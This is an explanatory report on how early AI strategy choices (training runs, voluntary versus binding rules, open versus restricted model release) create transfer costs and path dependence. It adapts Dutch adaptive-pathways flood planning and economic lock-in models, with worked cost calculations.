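# The cost of switching between AI strategies, and how early choices limit later ones

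## Strategic plans for AI and the cost of changing between them

An AI strategy is a developer's or government's plan for which AI systems to build or permit, how fast, under what rules, and who gets access to them. Developers and governments may have to switch strategies if a model turns out to be more dangerous than its makers expected, a rival catches up, or an election brings in a government with other priorities. The cost of switching depends partly on what the old strategy left behind, such as contracts, data centres, customers, statutes, or copies of a model on other people's computers. This part of the cost often grows over time, so an early choice can limit later ones even when nobody intended it to.

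### A training run stopped halfway

Suppose a developer stops partway through training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time). The training run is a small part of what the developer has spent by then. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Stopping recovers none of this money, though the developer keeps what it learned.

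The cost of the stop now depends more on commitments to future spending. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 ahead of a planned sale of shares. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the company had spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in six months. It had also committed to at least $475 billion of future purchases from cloud companies, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported that a week later Anthropic told the US securities regulator it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion before the end of 2030.

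A developer with contracts like these keeps paying for the chips after it stops the run. Stopping costs the developer the next model and the revenue from it, minus what it can earn by using the chips for other work, such as answering existing customers' requests. The chip payments are not part of this cost because they are due either way.

Frontier training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to figures that Epoch AI (2026) updated in November, so a training run begun two years earlier would have cost roughly a twelfth as much. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's business, which depends on the next model, grew even faster. Its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to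 a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

These figures show the scale of what a stop puts at risk, not what it would cost, because a developer that abandons one run does not lose all its customers. Stopping has become easier in one respect, because the cost of a run rose about twelvefold while revenue rose more than sixtyfold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also counts $131 billion that the company has on hand. Anthropic could write off a failed run more easily than in 2024, but it would find it much harder to give up the market position that the run was meant to defend.

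### The adaptive-pathways method

Dutch water planning has useful terms for changes of this kind. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) object to the usual practice of choosing one best plan for the single most likely future, because when the future turns out differently, the plan fails and officials improvise. They propose working out later changes of plan at the start, as pathways. A pathway is a sequence of policies in which a later policy replaces or adds to an earlier one when conditions change.

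Every policy on a pathway is useful only until it reaches a tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting its objective. For example, a dike of a given height fails at a given water level, and the water might reach that level in 2050 or 2080, depending on the climate. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when a policy reaches its tipping point its sell-by date. They need only a rough estimate of it, such as fifty years on average, forty at the earliest and sixty at the latest.

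The procedure has ten steps. Planners first define measurable criteria for success and compare them with a range of possible futures in which nobody adopts a new policy. Where there is a gap, they list policies that might close it, estimate each one's sell-by date, discard the ineffective ones and arrange the rest in sequences, called routes. They then pick two to four preferred routes, which may reflect different values. Next they choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which a prepared action begins. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point if the next policy takes years to build. The points where preferred routes diverge are decision points. The resulting plan separates actions to take now from those that can wait, and includes a few to take now only because they keep a later option open.

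The method's diagram resembles a metro map. Each line is a policy, a terminal marks the policy's tipping point, and transfer stations show where planners can switch to another policy. In one example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can switch to any of four others. Two of these meet the targets for the full century in every climate scenario. A third works for about five years before another change is needed. The fourth also lasts the century, except in one scenario. A scorecard beside the map lists the costs and side effects of each complete route.

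Their main case is the IJsselmeer, a large lake that a dam separates from the sea. The lake drains into the sea by gravity and stores fresh water for dry summers. As the sea rises, the government can let the lake rise with it and heighten the surrounding dikes, or it can hold the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Both keep the land dry, but choosing the pumps rules out every plan for summer water that relies on a fuller lake. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that current policy would be adequate for about thirty years and that nobody would need the higher lake before 2080. They therefore advised leaving that option for later and, as a precaution, adopting planning rules that allow only structures that can cope with higher water on land outside the dikes.

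### Transfer cost, path dependence and lock-in

Those building rules exist because of a transfer cost, the extra cost of moving from one policy to another that results from what the first policy left behind. If ordinary houses fill the shore while the lake stays low, someone has to move or protect them before the water can rise. The price of the higher dikes is not a transfer cost, because the government would have paid it even if the shore were empty. Later researchers estimated transfer costs for a Dutch river.

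A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The electricity used so far to train the half-trained model is a sunk cost and should carry no weight in the decision to stop. The loss of customers who leave because the new model never arrives is a transfer cost, which should count in that decision. The two are easy to confuse, partly because past spending can change what later options cost. An existing data centre, for example, makes it cheaper to continue with the plan it was built for, so the alternatives look expensive by comparison.

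Path dependence is the process in which earlier choices reinforce themselves and so limit later ones or change how difficult they are. It can end in lock-in, when leaving has become so difficult that change no longer comes from within. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate about existential risk from AI, notes that lock-in often results less from technical merit than from coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines and sometimes small accidents. Its AI example is the difference between models that anyone can download and models that a company keeps on its own servers, which already shape different ecosystems of users and rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early regulatory interventions can also set AI on a course that is hard to correct with later rules, and recommends that legislators include provisions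 for revision and rollback in a policy from the outset.

### Costly to reverse and impossible to reverse

People use "irreversible" for two different situations. In the first, a decision can be reversed, but with losses. A developer that stops a training run can save the half-trained model and, with enough money, resume next year, though it will have lost time, revenue and perhaps staff. A parliament can repeal a statute, though this takes another political fight and firms will already have spent money on compliance. Someone can in principle put a number on these losses and weigh it against the benefit of changing course.

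Publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, cannot be reversed once other people have copied the file. Copies will remain even if the developer deletes its own and a government bans distribution. On the metro map, this is a missing line rather than a transfer with a high fare. Because there is no transfer cost to estimate for the way back, the holder of the plan has to weigh the consequences before choosing to publish.

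When a decision cannot be reversed, there are still ways to respond to its effects. A government that cannot recall a model can strengthen the defences of likely targets and estimate what that will cost. Sometimes only part of a decision is irreversible. A developer can stop releasing new models openly at any time, though it cannot recall those it has already released. Some delays are also partly irreversible, because a firm that pauses alone can resume work but cannot recover the months in which others moved ahead.

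### The main strategies

The plans a developer or government might have for AI fall into three groups, concerning speed, rules and release. The right-hand column of the table gives illustrative conditions for a tipping point in each.

| Strategy | What its holder does | A condition under which it would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Continued iterative development | Trains stronger models, releases them, and corrects faults as they appear | A fault does more harm than later correction can repair |
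| Pacing | Deliberately slows the growth of capabilities without a halt | Developers outside the arrangement keep their speed and overtake |
| Pause | Halts the training of more capable models | Someone trains in secret, or the safety work that the pause was for does not get done |
| Voluntary rules | Publishes commitments that no court enforces | A signatory breaks a commitment and suffers nothing for it |
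| Binding rules | Legislates duties and penalties | The technology outgrows the definitions in the law |
| Open release | Lets anyone download, copy and modify the model (an open-weight model) | The model has a dangerous ability that outside safeguards cannot contain |
| Restricted release | Keeps the weights and sells or grants access | Thieves or independent developers obtain an equivalent model |

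Most holders combine these plans. A company can continue development under voluntary commitments while keeping its model weights private, and later change one of these elements without changing the others. This report covers three such changes in detail: from continued frontier development to a pause, from voluntary commitments to binding law, and from open to restricted release. Contracts and competitors are major obstacles to a pause, institutions to binding law, and copies already in circulation to restricted release.

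### Who holds the plan

When a single developer stops, the transfer cost to the whole economy is much smaller than the cost to the developer, because its customers can quickly go elsewhere. Herrera and Kahn note that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so competitors would gain most of the revenue that Anthropic lost. Cloud companies would still collect their fees for as long as Anthropic could pay. The loss to the economy would consist mainly of whatever the missing model would have done better than its substitutes.

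The developer weighs its own losses and gains when it decides. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it successfully uses AI to speed up its own AI research. If that is right, a company that pauses alone loses far more than the use of its chips, and the pause may add little safety if its rivals carry on.

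A state can remove part of this problem by stopping all the developers on its territory at once. No domestic competitor then profits, though foreign ones may. But the state may be a developer too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four geopolitical scenarios, including a US national project in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. A government in that position would have to stop its own programme. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think catastrophe likely by default, want governments to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. If many states stopped together, few competitors would remain to profit, but the states would have to pay for negotiation and for checking that everyone complied.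 The cost of the same switch therefore depends on whether a single developer, one state or many states make it, and an estimate means little without that information.

### How well the method fits AI

The method comes from water management, and its use for AI is an extension. Haasnoot and colleagues called their lake case a simplified illustration and asked for tests in other policy domains. Werners, Wise and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation pathways*, found nineteen distinct cases, all in land and water management, and judged the usefulness of the approach unproven, especially where the parties dispute the goals. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers and found the method moving into practice in several countries. Water and agriculture are the most common policy domains on their list, which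 also includes transport and climate mitigation but not AI. Both reviews searched the literature on climate adaptation, so the absence of AI cases shows that the method is untested for AI, not that it wouldn't work.

Related ideas appear in energy planning and AI policy. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) maps which energy strategy planners would regret least under different conditions, and compares these maps with tipping points in the Dutch method. In AI policy, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that officials borrow adaptive management from climate and environmental governance. It lists frameworks that already allow for change, including the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the institute calls a "living document". A Dutch planner would want more than this, because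 a willingness to revise does not specify which observation will trigger a revision or what will replace the current text.

Werners and colleagues observe that early applications assumed a decision-maker with a clear mandate and stable goals. Haasnoot and colleagues did allow for disagreement in their lake study. They drew separate preferred routes for people who trust government control, people who put nature first and people who trust markets, and found that all of them could begin with more efficient use of water. But everyone shared one map, and one government would act on it. In AI, several actors each have their own map, and a move by one shifts the tipping points of the others. For example, a company's decision to release its model weights can make another country's policy of restricting access ineffective.

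A second difficulty is that a plan for the lake can work for decades, while a plan for AI may last only a year or two, which leaves little time between a trigger and the point when the next policy must already be working. Developers, unlike the sea, can also react to being measured. They know their models' abilities before anyone else does and may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a signpost that depends on their reports can fail just when a government needs it. Even for rivers, Haasnoot and colleagues found that the obvious signal, peak flow, varies too much from year to year to reveal a changing climate in time. They preferred slower quantities that an outsider can observe, such as land use and the crops that farmers plant. The nearest equivalents in AI are probably physical, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the power it draws, but these track what a model can do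 only loosely.

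## How transfer costs are calculated

Economists usually compare public works by cost-benefit analysis. They add up each project's benefits and costs over a fixed period, give later amounts less weight, and prefer the project with the highest total. This method tends to leave out transfer costs because it covers one decision at a time, so they appear only in the next project's budget. The period is also often shorter than the life of the works. The US Army Corps of Engineers normally looks 30 years ahead, while water infrastructure typically operates for more than 50.

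Haasnoot and colleagues extended cost-benefit analysis in 2020, according to a review by IADC, an association of dredging companies. They analysed a longer period, compared sequences of measures under several scenarios, and estimated the cost of transferring from one measure to the next.

### The value of a pathway

For a pathway with one switch, the value is the discounted benefits minus the costs of the first measure, the transfer and the second measure:

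$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \frac{B_t - C_{1,t} - C_{2,t}}{(1+r)^t} - \frac{T_s}{(1+r)^s}$$

$V$ is the net present value of the pathway and $H$ is the last year counted. $B_t$ is the benefit in year $t$, which for a flood defence is mainly the damage it prevents. $C_{1,t}$ and $C_{2,t}$ are the costs of the first and second measures in that year, including construction and upkeep. The switch happens in year $s$ at a transfer cost of $T_s$, and $r$ is the annual discount rate.

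The planner does not freely choose $s$, because it depends on when the first measure reaches its tipping point, which varies by scenario. The same pathway therefore has a different value in each scenario. The group reported these values separately and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

After discounting, a later switch costs more than an early one only if the transfer cost grows faster than the discount rate. Suppose a switch would cost 100 units now but is made in forty years, and the discount rate is 3%. If the cost stays fixed, it counts as about 31 units today. If it grows by 2% a year, it counts as about 68, and if it grows by more than 3% a year, it counts as more than 100.

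A plan with many switches needs a longer calculation. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which presents a formal model of how to set up work between people and AI, uses a Bellman equation. This equation values each choice by its immediate payoff plus the value of the situation it leaves behind. That situation has to include the setup inherited from the previous period, because otherwise the model would omit future switching costs, which depend on that setup.

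### The Waal river case

The group tried the formula on a simplified version of the Waal, a Dutch river with dikes on both sides. In this version, the river floods when the inflow exceeds 14,000 cubic metres per second. Climate change raises the flow that the defences must handle. It reaches 20,000 cubic metres per second after 80 years in a fast scenario and 100 years in a slow one.

The government can raise the dikes by half a metre (the low dike) or a metre (the high dike), or widen the riverbed on a small or large scale. The low dike and the small widening can each handle flows up to 17,000, which is halfway, so each reaches its tipping point after about 40 years in the fast scenario and 50 in the slow one. The four measures combine into six pathways.

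| Pathway | First measure | Later measure | Transfer cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High dike | None | None |
| 2 | Low dike | High dike | None, though raising a dike twice costs more than raising it once |
| 3 | Small widening | Low dike | None |
| 4 | Low dike | Small widening | High, because the dike and many houses have to move |
| 5 | Small widening | Large widening | Lower, because the change affects less built-up land |
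| 6 | Large widening | None | None |

All six pathways end with the same capacity of 20,000. The group valued the damage they avoid at 56 units of an invented currency a year in the fast scenario and 45 in the slow one. Widening also brings environmental benefits, which the group set at 0.5% of the avoided damage for the small version and 0.7% for the large one. Benefits grow by 2% a year with the economy, and the discount rate is 3%. As in reality, dikes are cheaper than widening.

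Over 40 years, when no switch is necessary yet, the low dike ranks first in both scenarios. The high dike and the large widening rank last because the government has paid for capacity it doesn't need yet. Over 80 years the government has to switch, and pathway 3, a small widening followed by a low dike, ranks first. A planner who looked only 40 years ahead would therefore start with the low dike instead of the small widening.

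### Why the order matters

Pathways 3 and 4 end with the same low dike and the same widened river, but pathway 3 starts with the widening and pathway 4 with the dike. Without transfer costs they score about equally, even though pathway 3 costs more early on. With transfer costs, pathway 3 is clearly better. Building the dike first makes the land behind it safer, so people build there, and a government that wants to widen the river decades later has to move them and rebuild their houses elsewhere. Pathway 3 largely avoids this because it widens the river before most of the houses exist.

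The group assumed that the transfer cost grows this way, but there is evidence for the mechanism. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues compare thousands of American levees (dikes) with about seventy years of land-cover maps. After a levee went up, urban expansion on the floodplain behind it accelerated by 62%, compared with 29% in the county as a whole. This is a correlation, and authorities may also have built levees where they expected towns to grow. The effect later weakened and then reversed, which Ding, Lin and colleagues tentatively attribute to regulation. A transfer cost of this kind doesn't have to grow if the government restricts building.

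In the Waal case, the path changes the cost of reaching a given end state. A path can also change which end state is best. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* models Switzerland's transition to net-zero emissions in 1,000 scenarios and finds that the best energy system for 2050 depends on the path the country follows up to 2035.

### What the ranking is sensitive to

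Without the environmental benefits, Pathway 3 loses its lead and the low dike becomes the preferred first measure. These benefits are worth only half a percent of the avoided damage for the small widening, and they are among the hardest items to price, so I would not read much into the exact order of the top pathways.

The discount rate can also change which pathway ranks first. If the group raises it and leaves economic growth unchanged, the distant transfer cost and the later benefits both shrink, and pathway 2 (a low dike, then a high one) ranks first. If growth and the discount rate rise together, as the World Bank recommends, the values change but the ranking stays the same. Raising growth alone also preserves the ranking, but it widens the gap between pathways with and without transfer costs.

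The choice of period can also distort the comparison. A 45-year analysis would include the transfer in the fast climate scenario but exclude it in the slow one, where the tipping point comes five years later.

*Optimal dynamic climate adaptation pathways* (2024), a study of flood protection in New York City, shows how much discounting can matter over long periods. The total value of an investment sequence ranged from about $328 billion to less than $1 billion, depending on the discount rate. At 6%, the two sequences being compared were worth about the same.

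### A storm barrier and an empty reservoir

The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, shows how hard it can be to isolate a transfer cost. It cost €450 million in the 1990s. If the sea rises faster than the barrier's designers expected, its useful life may end about 25 years early, because it would have to close so often that it would obstruct the port. Replacing it would cost about €956 million, including €10 million to dismantle the old barrier. Only the €10 million is clearly a transfer cost, since most of the rest is the price of the new barrier.

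Larger transfer costs may arise in the surrounding area. The government could let the water rise higher before the barrier closes, but according to Deltaprogramma, the Dutch flood-protection programme, this would require strengthening the dikes, setting aside land for them, and building higher on land outside them. For a sea-level rise of more than two metres, Deltaprogramma has worked out six alternatives that differ in how far they close the region's connections to the sea. In September, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that a review had recommended starting preparations now for the barrier's replacement.

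The other project is Optima Lake in Oklahoma, where the federal government had spent about $50 million on a three-mile dam by 1978, according to *What's Next for 'Lake' Optima, the Reservoir That Never Filled?* (Layden, 2013). The lake never formed because the climate was dry and development upstream took more water than planners had foreseen. The $50 million is a sunk cost. *Amendment #858*, a US Senate proposal to sell the land, objected that the Army Corps of Engineers was still spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on maintenance. Maintenance is a cost of keeping the site, so a planner should subtract it from the cost of giving the site up. In 2022 the Corps was still asking the public what to do with the site (Goodeyon, 2022, *Optima Disposition Study Public Meeting Set for Oct. 5*).

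### A toy calculation for AI

The same arithmetic can be applied to AI with invented numbers. Suppose a government can start cautiously or fast. The cautious start costs 10 units now and makes a later change of policy free. The fast start costs nothing extra, but a later switch costs 5 units at first, and this price grows by 60% a year. The government has a 50% chance of needing the switch and discounts at 5% a year. If the switch would come after $t$ years, the expected cost of the fast start is:

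$$E_t = 0.5 \times 5 \times \left(\frac{1.6}{1.05}\right)^t$$

| Years until the switch | Discounted cost if the switch is necessary | Expected cost of the fast start | Cheaper start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 3.8 | Fast |
| 2 | 11.6 | 5.8 | Fast |
| 3 | 17.7 | 8.8 | Fast |
| 4 | 27.0 | 13.5 | Cautious |
| 5 | 41.1 | 20.5 | Cautious |

If the transfer cost grows by 60% a year, the fast start stays cheaper for about 3.3 years, and then the ranking reverses. The discount rate matters little over so short a period. With no discounting, the ranking reverses just before year three, and at 10% it reverses after 3.7 years. The growth rate matters much more. At 30% a year, the fast start stays cheaper for six and a half years, and at 2%, the rate of economic growth in the Waal case, it always stays cheaper. The 60% is an assumption, and the recent growth of AI spending can't simply replace it,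 because a transfer cost may grow faster or more slowly than spending.

A fast start would probably also bring earlier benefits. If these were worth 5 units, the flip would come about a year later. The delay is so short because the transfer cost grows by more than half every year.

The 50% probability is hard to defend, but a government can instead calculate how likely the switch must be before the cautious start is the better choice. This threshold is 57% for a switch after three years, 37% after four and 24% after five. An official who believes only that the chance is between 30% and 60% would choose the cautious start for a switch five years away, but could not decide for one three years away.

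Averages also don't show how much outcomes vary. After three years the fast start is cheaper on average, but in half of all cases the government pays 17.7 units, compared with the 10 it would have paid for the cautious option. IADC therefore recommends reporting the probability of a loss alongside the average value. The toy calculation also leaves out quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until the government knows more.

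### The parts of an AI transfer cost

A real estimate would replace the 5 units with a sum of several parts:

- Write-offs are the future earnings that existing assets lose because of the switch, minus what they can earn in another use. What the assets cost to build is sunk.
- Replacement is the extra work of removing one system and fitting another. A hospital that has organised its records around one AI model may have to convert files and retrain staff. The price of the new model counts only if the earlier choice made it higher.
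- Delay is the benefit that people miss between the end of the old policy and the day the new one works.
- Loss of position is the lasting advantage that rivals gain, such as customers and staff who do not return when a developer resumes work.
- Institutional rebuilding is the cost of changing laws, agencies, contracts and habits that grew up around the old policy.

Rebuilding institutions may also involve changing the models themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that have lasting effects on how later models behave. Its examples include alignment procedures and the rules for which instructions a model prioritizes. Regulatory habits can persist too. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes regulators' narrow focus on direct environmental effects as a form of "governance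 lock-in".

The parts of a transfer cost can overlap. If a customer leaves during a pause and never returns, an analyst might count the lost revenue twice, once as delay and once as loss of position. The total also depends on whether it covers one developer's costs or a whole country's.

### Where the method strains

AI companies react to both rules and measurement. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes firms that spread functions across jurisdictions, split systems into modules to avoid legal thresholds, or replace a regulated practice with an equivalent one. These responses can change a new law's costs and benefits before it takes full effect. In their review of a decade of pathways studies, Haasnoot and colleagues list how actors influence one another as a problem that still needs work. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* suggests comparing how policies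 rank under different plausible responses. This is sensible, but the number of cases grows quickly when several companies and governments can each respond in several ways.

The formula also assumes that someone will carry out the second measure. In New Zealand, people involved in flood planning preferred a stronger measure immediately, even at the risk of overspending, because they did not trust that later steps would follow. A plan to develop AI quickly now and pause later has the same weakness. If the government may be unwilling or unable to pause, the calculation has to include the harm of continuing.

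Some of that harm has no agreed monetary value. If analysts leave out a possible loss of human control over AI, they implicitly value it at zero, but if they assign it a huge value, that number alone determines the result. They can instead calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the ranking, and let decision-makers judge whether it could be that large. Another option is to set a limit on acceptable risk and compare costs only among the pathways that stay within it.

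The person who chooses a pathway may not bear its costs. UC Davis reports that the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly to farms. In the researchers' models, the levee also raises the water in Hannibal, Missouri, by as much as eight feet. A calculation for the farms alone would omit this effect. Similarly, a developer's estimate of the cost of no longer releasing open-weight models can omit what other people must spend to defend themselves against the copies already in circulation.

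## How a path becomes harder to leave

In the toy calculation, the result depended mostly on how fast the transfer cost grows. It grows when each step along a path makes continuing on it more attractive than the alternatives. Economists call this increasing returns and have studied it in competing firms, technologies and institutions. Political scientists have applied the idea to politics.

### Five mechanisms

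*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists four causes of increasing returns, taken from the economist Brian Arthur: high fixed costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Coordination includes network effects and complementary products, and counting these separately gives five mechanisms.

High fixed costs favour a supplier that already has customers. Suppose a product costs 100 units to develop and 1 unit per customer to supply. With a hundred customers, the supplier covers its costs by charging each of them 2 units. A rival with the same development cost might supply each customer for half a unit, but with only ten customers it would have to charge each of them 10.5 units to cover its costs. AI models have a similar cost structure, because a training run costs the same however many people use the model.

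As people use a product, they learn how to improve it and become more skilled at using it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers had experience of them in flight. People have no such experience with an untried alternative. In *Defining and operationalizing path dependency*, Hanger-Kopp, Thaler and colleagues (2021) note that flood engineers have calibrated their models to standard structures. Officials can therefore predict the effect of another dike better than that of a new approach, so they tend to reject the new approach.

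A network effect makes a product more useful to each person as more people use it. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. If more drivers happen to choose one side, everyone soon drives on it, and a small payment would not persuade individual drivers to switch.

Complementary products also make a path harder to leave, but less directly. Cars became more useful as people built roads, repair shops and filling stations, which attracted more drivers. In AI, the complements include data centres and the software that companies write around a particular model.

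Expectations affect which products people choose, because people don't want one that others will abandon. They can also keep a public policy in place. Groen, Alexander and colleagues (2022) found in *Re-examining policy stability in climate adaptation through a lock-in perspective* that people on England's coast expect the state to defend them from the sea, although they have no statutory right to this protection. They build with that expectation, and the added property makes further defences look like better value.

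Some technologies have the opposite tendency. Builders use the best sites for hydroelectric dams first, so each new dam costs more and other sources of power keep a share of the market.

### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how small accidents can decide which technology wins. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose one group values A at 10 and B at 8, a second group has the opposite preference, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The next arrival is equally likely to come from either group. A member of the first group chooses B when

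$$8 + 0.5\,n_B > 10 + 0.5\,n_A, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n_B - n_A > 4$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters. Once B leads by more than four adopters, both groups choose B, its lead grows with every arrival, and the market stays there.

At the start, both technologies are equally likely to win. If people who are indifferent follow their original preference, the market locks in after 25 arrivals on average. Once B leads by two, it has a 70% chance of winning, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

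A government can pay people to choose A again, but the payment needed rises by 0.5 units with each adopter added to B's lead.

| B's lead | Payment per person needed to win back the first group | Payment per person needed to win both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 0.5 | More than 4.5 |
| 10 | More than 3 | More than 7 |
| 20 | More than 8 | More than 12 |
| 100 | More than 48 | More than 52 |

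If the government pays only enough to attract the first group, new arrivals split evenly between A and B, so on average A does not catch up. If it pays enough to attract both groups and keeps paying, A eventually drives out B. Arthur therefore warned that subsidies are a poor way to keep two such technologies in balance.

The result depends on every new adopter continuing to add value. If the benefits of learning run out and returns level off, both technologies can survive.

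### Why institutions are harder to change

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, partly because political change usually requires collective action. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a voter who dislikes the party system can change it only if many others act too. Organisations that overcome this problem can last a long time. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold a century or more later and thirty had fallen below it. This shows that large organisations can last, but not that self-reinforcement is the reason.

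Politics also has many rules, and they bind even people who would prefer different ones. Unlike dissatisfied customers, these people can't go elsewhere. They adapt by learning specialised skills and building relationships that would lose value under different rules. People in power can also change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may become a large one.

Politicians have short time horizons. In 1981, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to address the long-term finances of Social Security, the US public pension system, because he saw them as "some other guy's problem". Changing course usually costs money now and brings benefits after the next election. Lawmakers may also deliberately make a policy hard to reverse, because their opponents might win that election.

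A government can sometimes leave a path more easily than a market can. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at the same time. The government could order this, and the costs of switching were fairly low.

### A test for path dependence

Hanger-Kopp and colleagues propose a test for flood management that is stricter than showing that history matters, since every decision has some effect on later ones. They look for a process that is locked in, with minor changes at most, and whose results fall short of a stated target. They then explain the lock-in by examining the initial situation, an unexpected event that started the path, and the mechanisms that have sustained it since.

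Evidence can refute a claim of lock-in under this test. If a region has always built levees but then relocates a large community out of the flood zone, Hanger-Kopp and colleagues would no longer call it locked in. To count, the decision has to be deliberate, depart from the old pattern and help meet the policy's goal.

The test is harder to apply when there is no agreed target. If a government has never said how much flood risk it accepts, nobody can show that its policy falls short. Likewise, nobody can show that a country is locked into an overly risky AI strategy unless the country has defined an acceptable level of risk.

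### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were locked in to it even though August Dvorak had designed a much better layout. Few people learned the Dvorak layout because typewriters that used it were rare, and manufacturers had little reason to make more while so few typists knew it. David also repeated a claim that retraining a typist to use Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days.

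That figure is hard to reconcile with lock-in. If it were right, an employer could have bought Dvorak machines, retrained its own typists and profited within weeks, without waiting for anyone else to switch. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis call the case "highly problematic". Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found hardly any examples of such an effect in real markets or in the laboratory.

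Video recorders are another popular example, but their history also suggests that an early lead can be fragile. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. In 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format and could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis report that VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

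Liebowitz and Margolis also question what should count as a failure. Some early choices last and do no harm. Others turn out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time, or correcting them would cost more than it gained. They accept that such cases are common, but call a choice inefficient only if people could have recognised the mistake and feasibly avoided it. They expect such mistakes to be rare in markets, because someone can usually profit by preventing them.

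Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice after more than fifty adoptions. Arthur's adopters choose A and get stuck with it. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the two options as building sites whose owners can charge rent. If the owners expect 100 firms to come, B's owner can afford to spend up to 2,090 units to attract them, and A's owner only 1,450. The firms should therefore choose B, provided its owner can foresee the gains and collect enough of them.

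Pierson replies that this argument works better for products than for institutions. An inventor can patent a product and investors can cover its early losses, but nobody can patent a better system of government. David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Early choices could therefore have lasting effects even if markets rarely fail. In *Path Dependence*, the critics Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for inferior locked-in outcomes in private markets, but add that less is known about other settings.

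Path dependence is still a problem for AI strategy, even though its critics have the better case on keyboards and video recorders. Nobody owns a pause, so nobody can pay its early costs and later recover them by charging everyone for the added safety. A mistake that nobody could have foreseen can also be hard to correct. Planners use pathways because they can't know which policy will fail, but they can compare how hard each would be to leave.

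### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, many people depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

Arthur's model shows the second half of the dilemma. When B leads by five, a payment of just over 0.5 units per person is enough to win back the first group, but at a lead of 100 it takes more than 48 units. If people discover B's faults only by using it, the payment needed rises as the evidence for switching accumulates.

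The dilemma is more serious when the transfer cost grows faster than knowledge. Developers can find some faults in an AI model while few people depend on it, by testing it before release or offering it to a small group first. Such tests reveal much less about effects that appear only after millions of people have used a model for years, such as changes in employment.

### How short entrenchment can become long

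A group that holds power for a limited time may be able to use that time to extend its hold. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (October 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines world government leaders who can secure their position for ten years. During that time they find a way to secure another twenty, and then another forty. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to hold power permanently.

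How long the leaders keep power depends on their risk of losing it in each period. If the risk stays at 10%, they have about a 35% chance of keeping power for ten periods. With each period twice as long as the last, those ten periods would span more than 10,000 years, though the leaders would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill's sequence is a thought experiment, and he gives no evidence of how often a short hold on power grows in this way.

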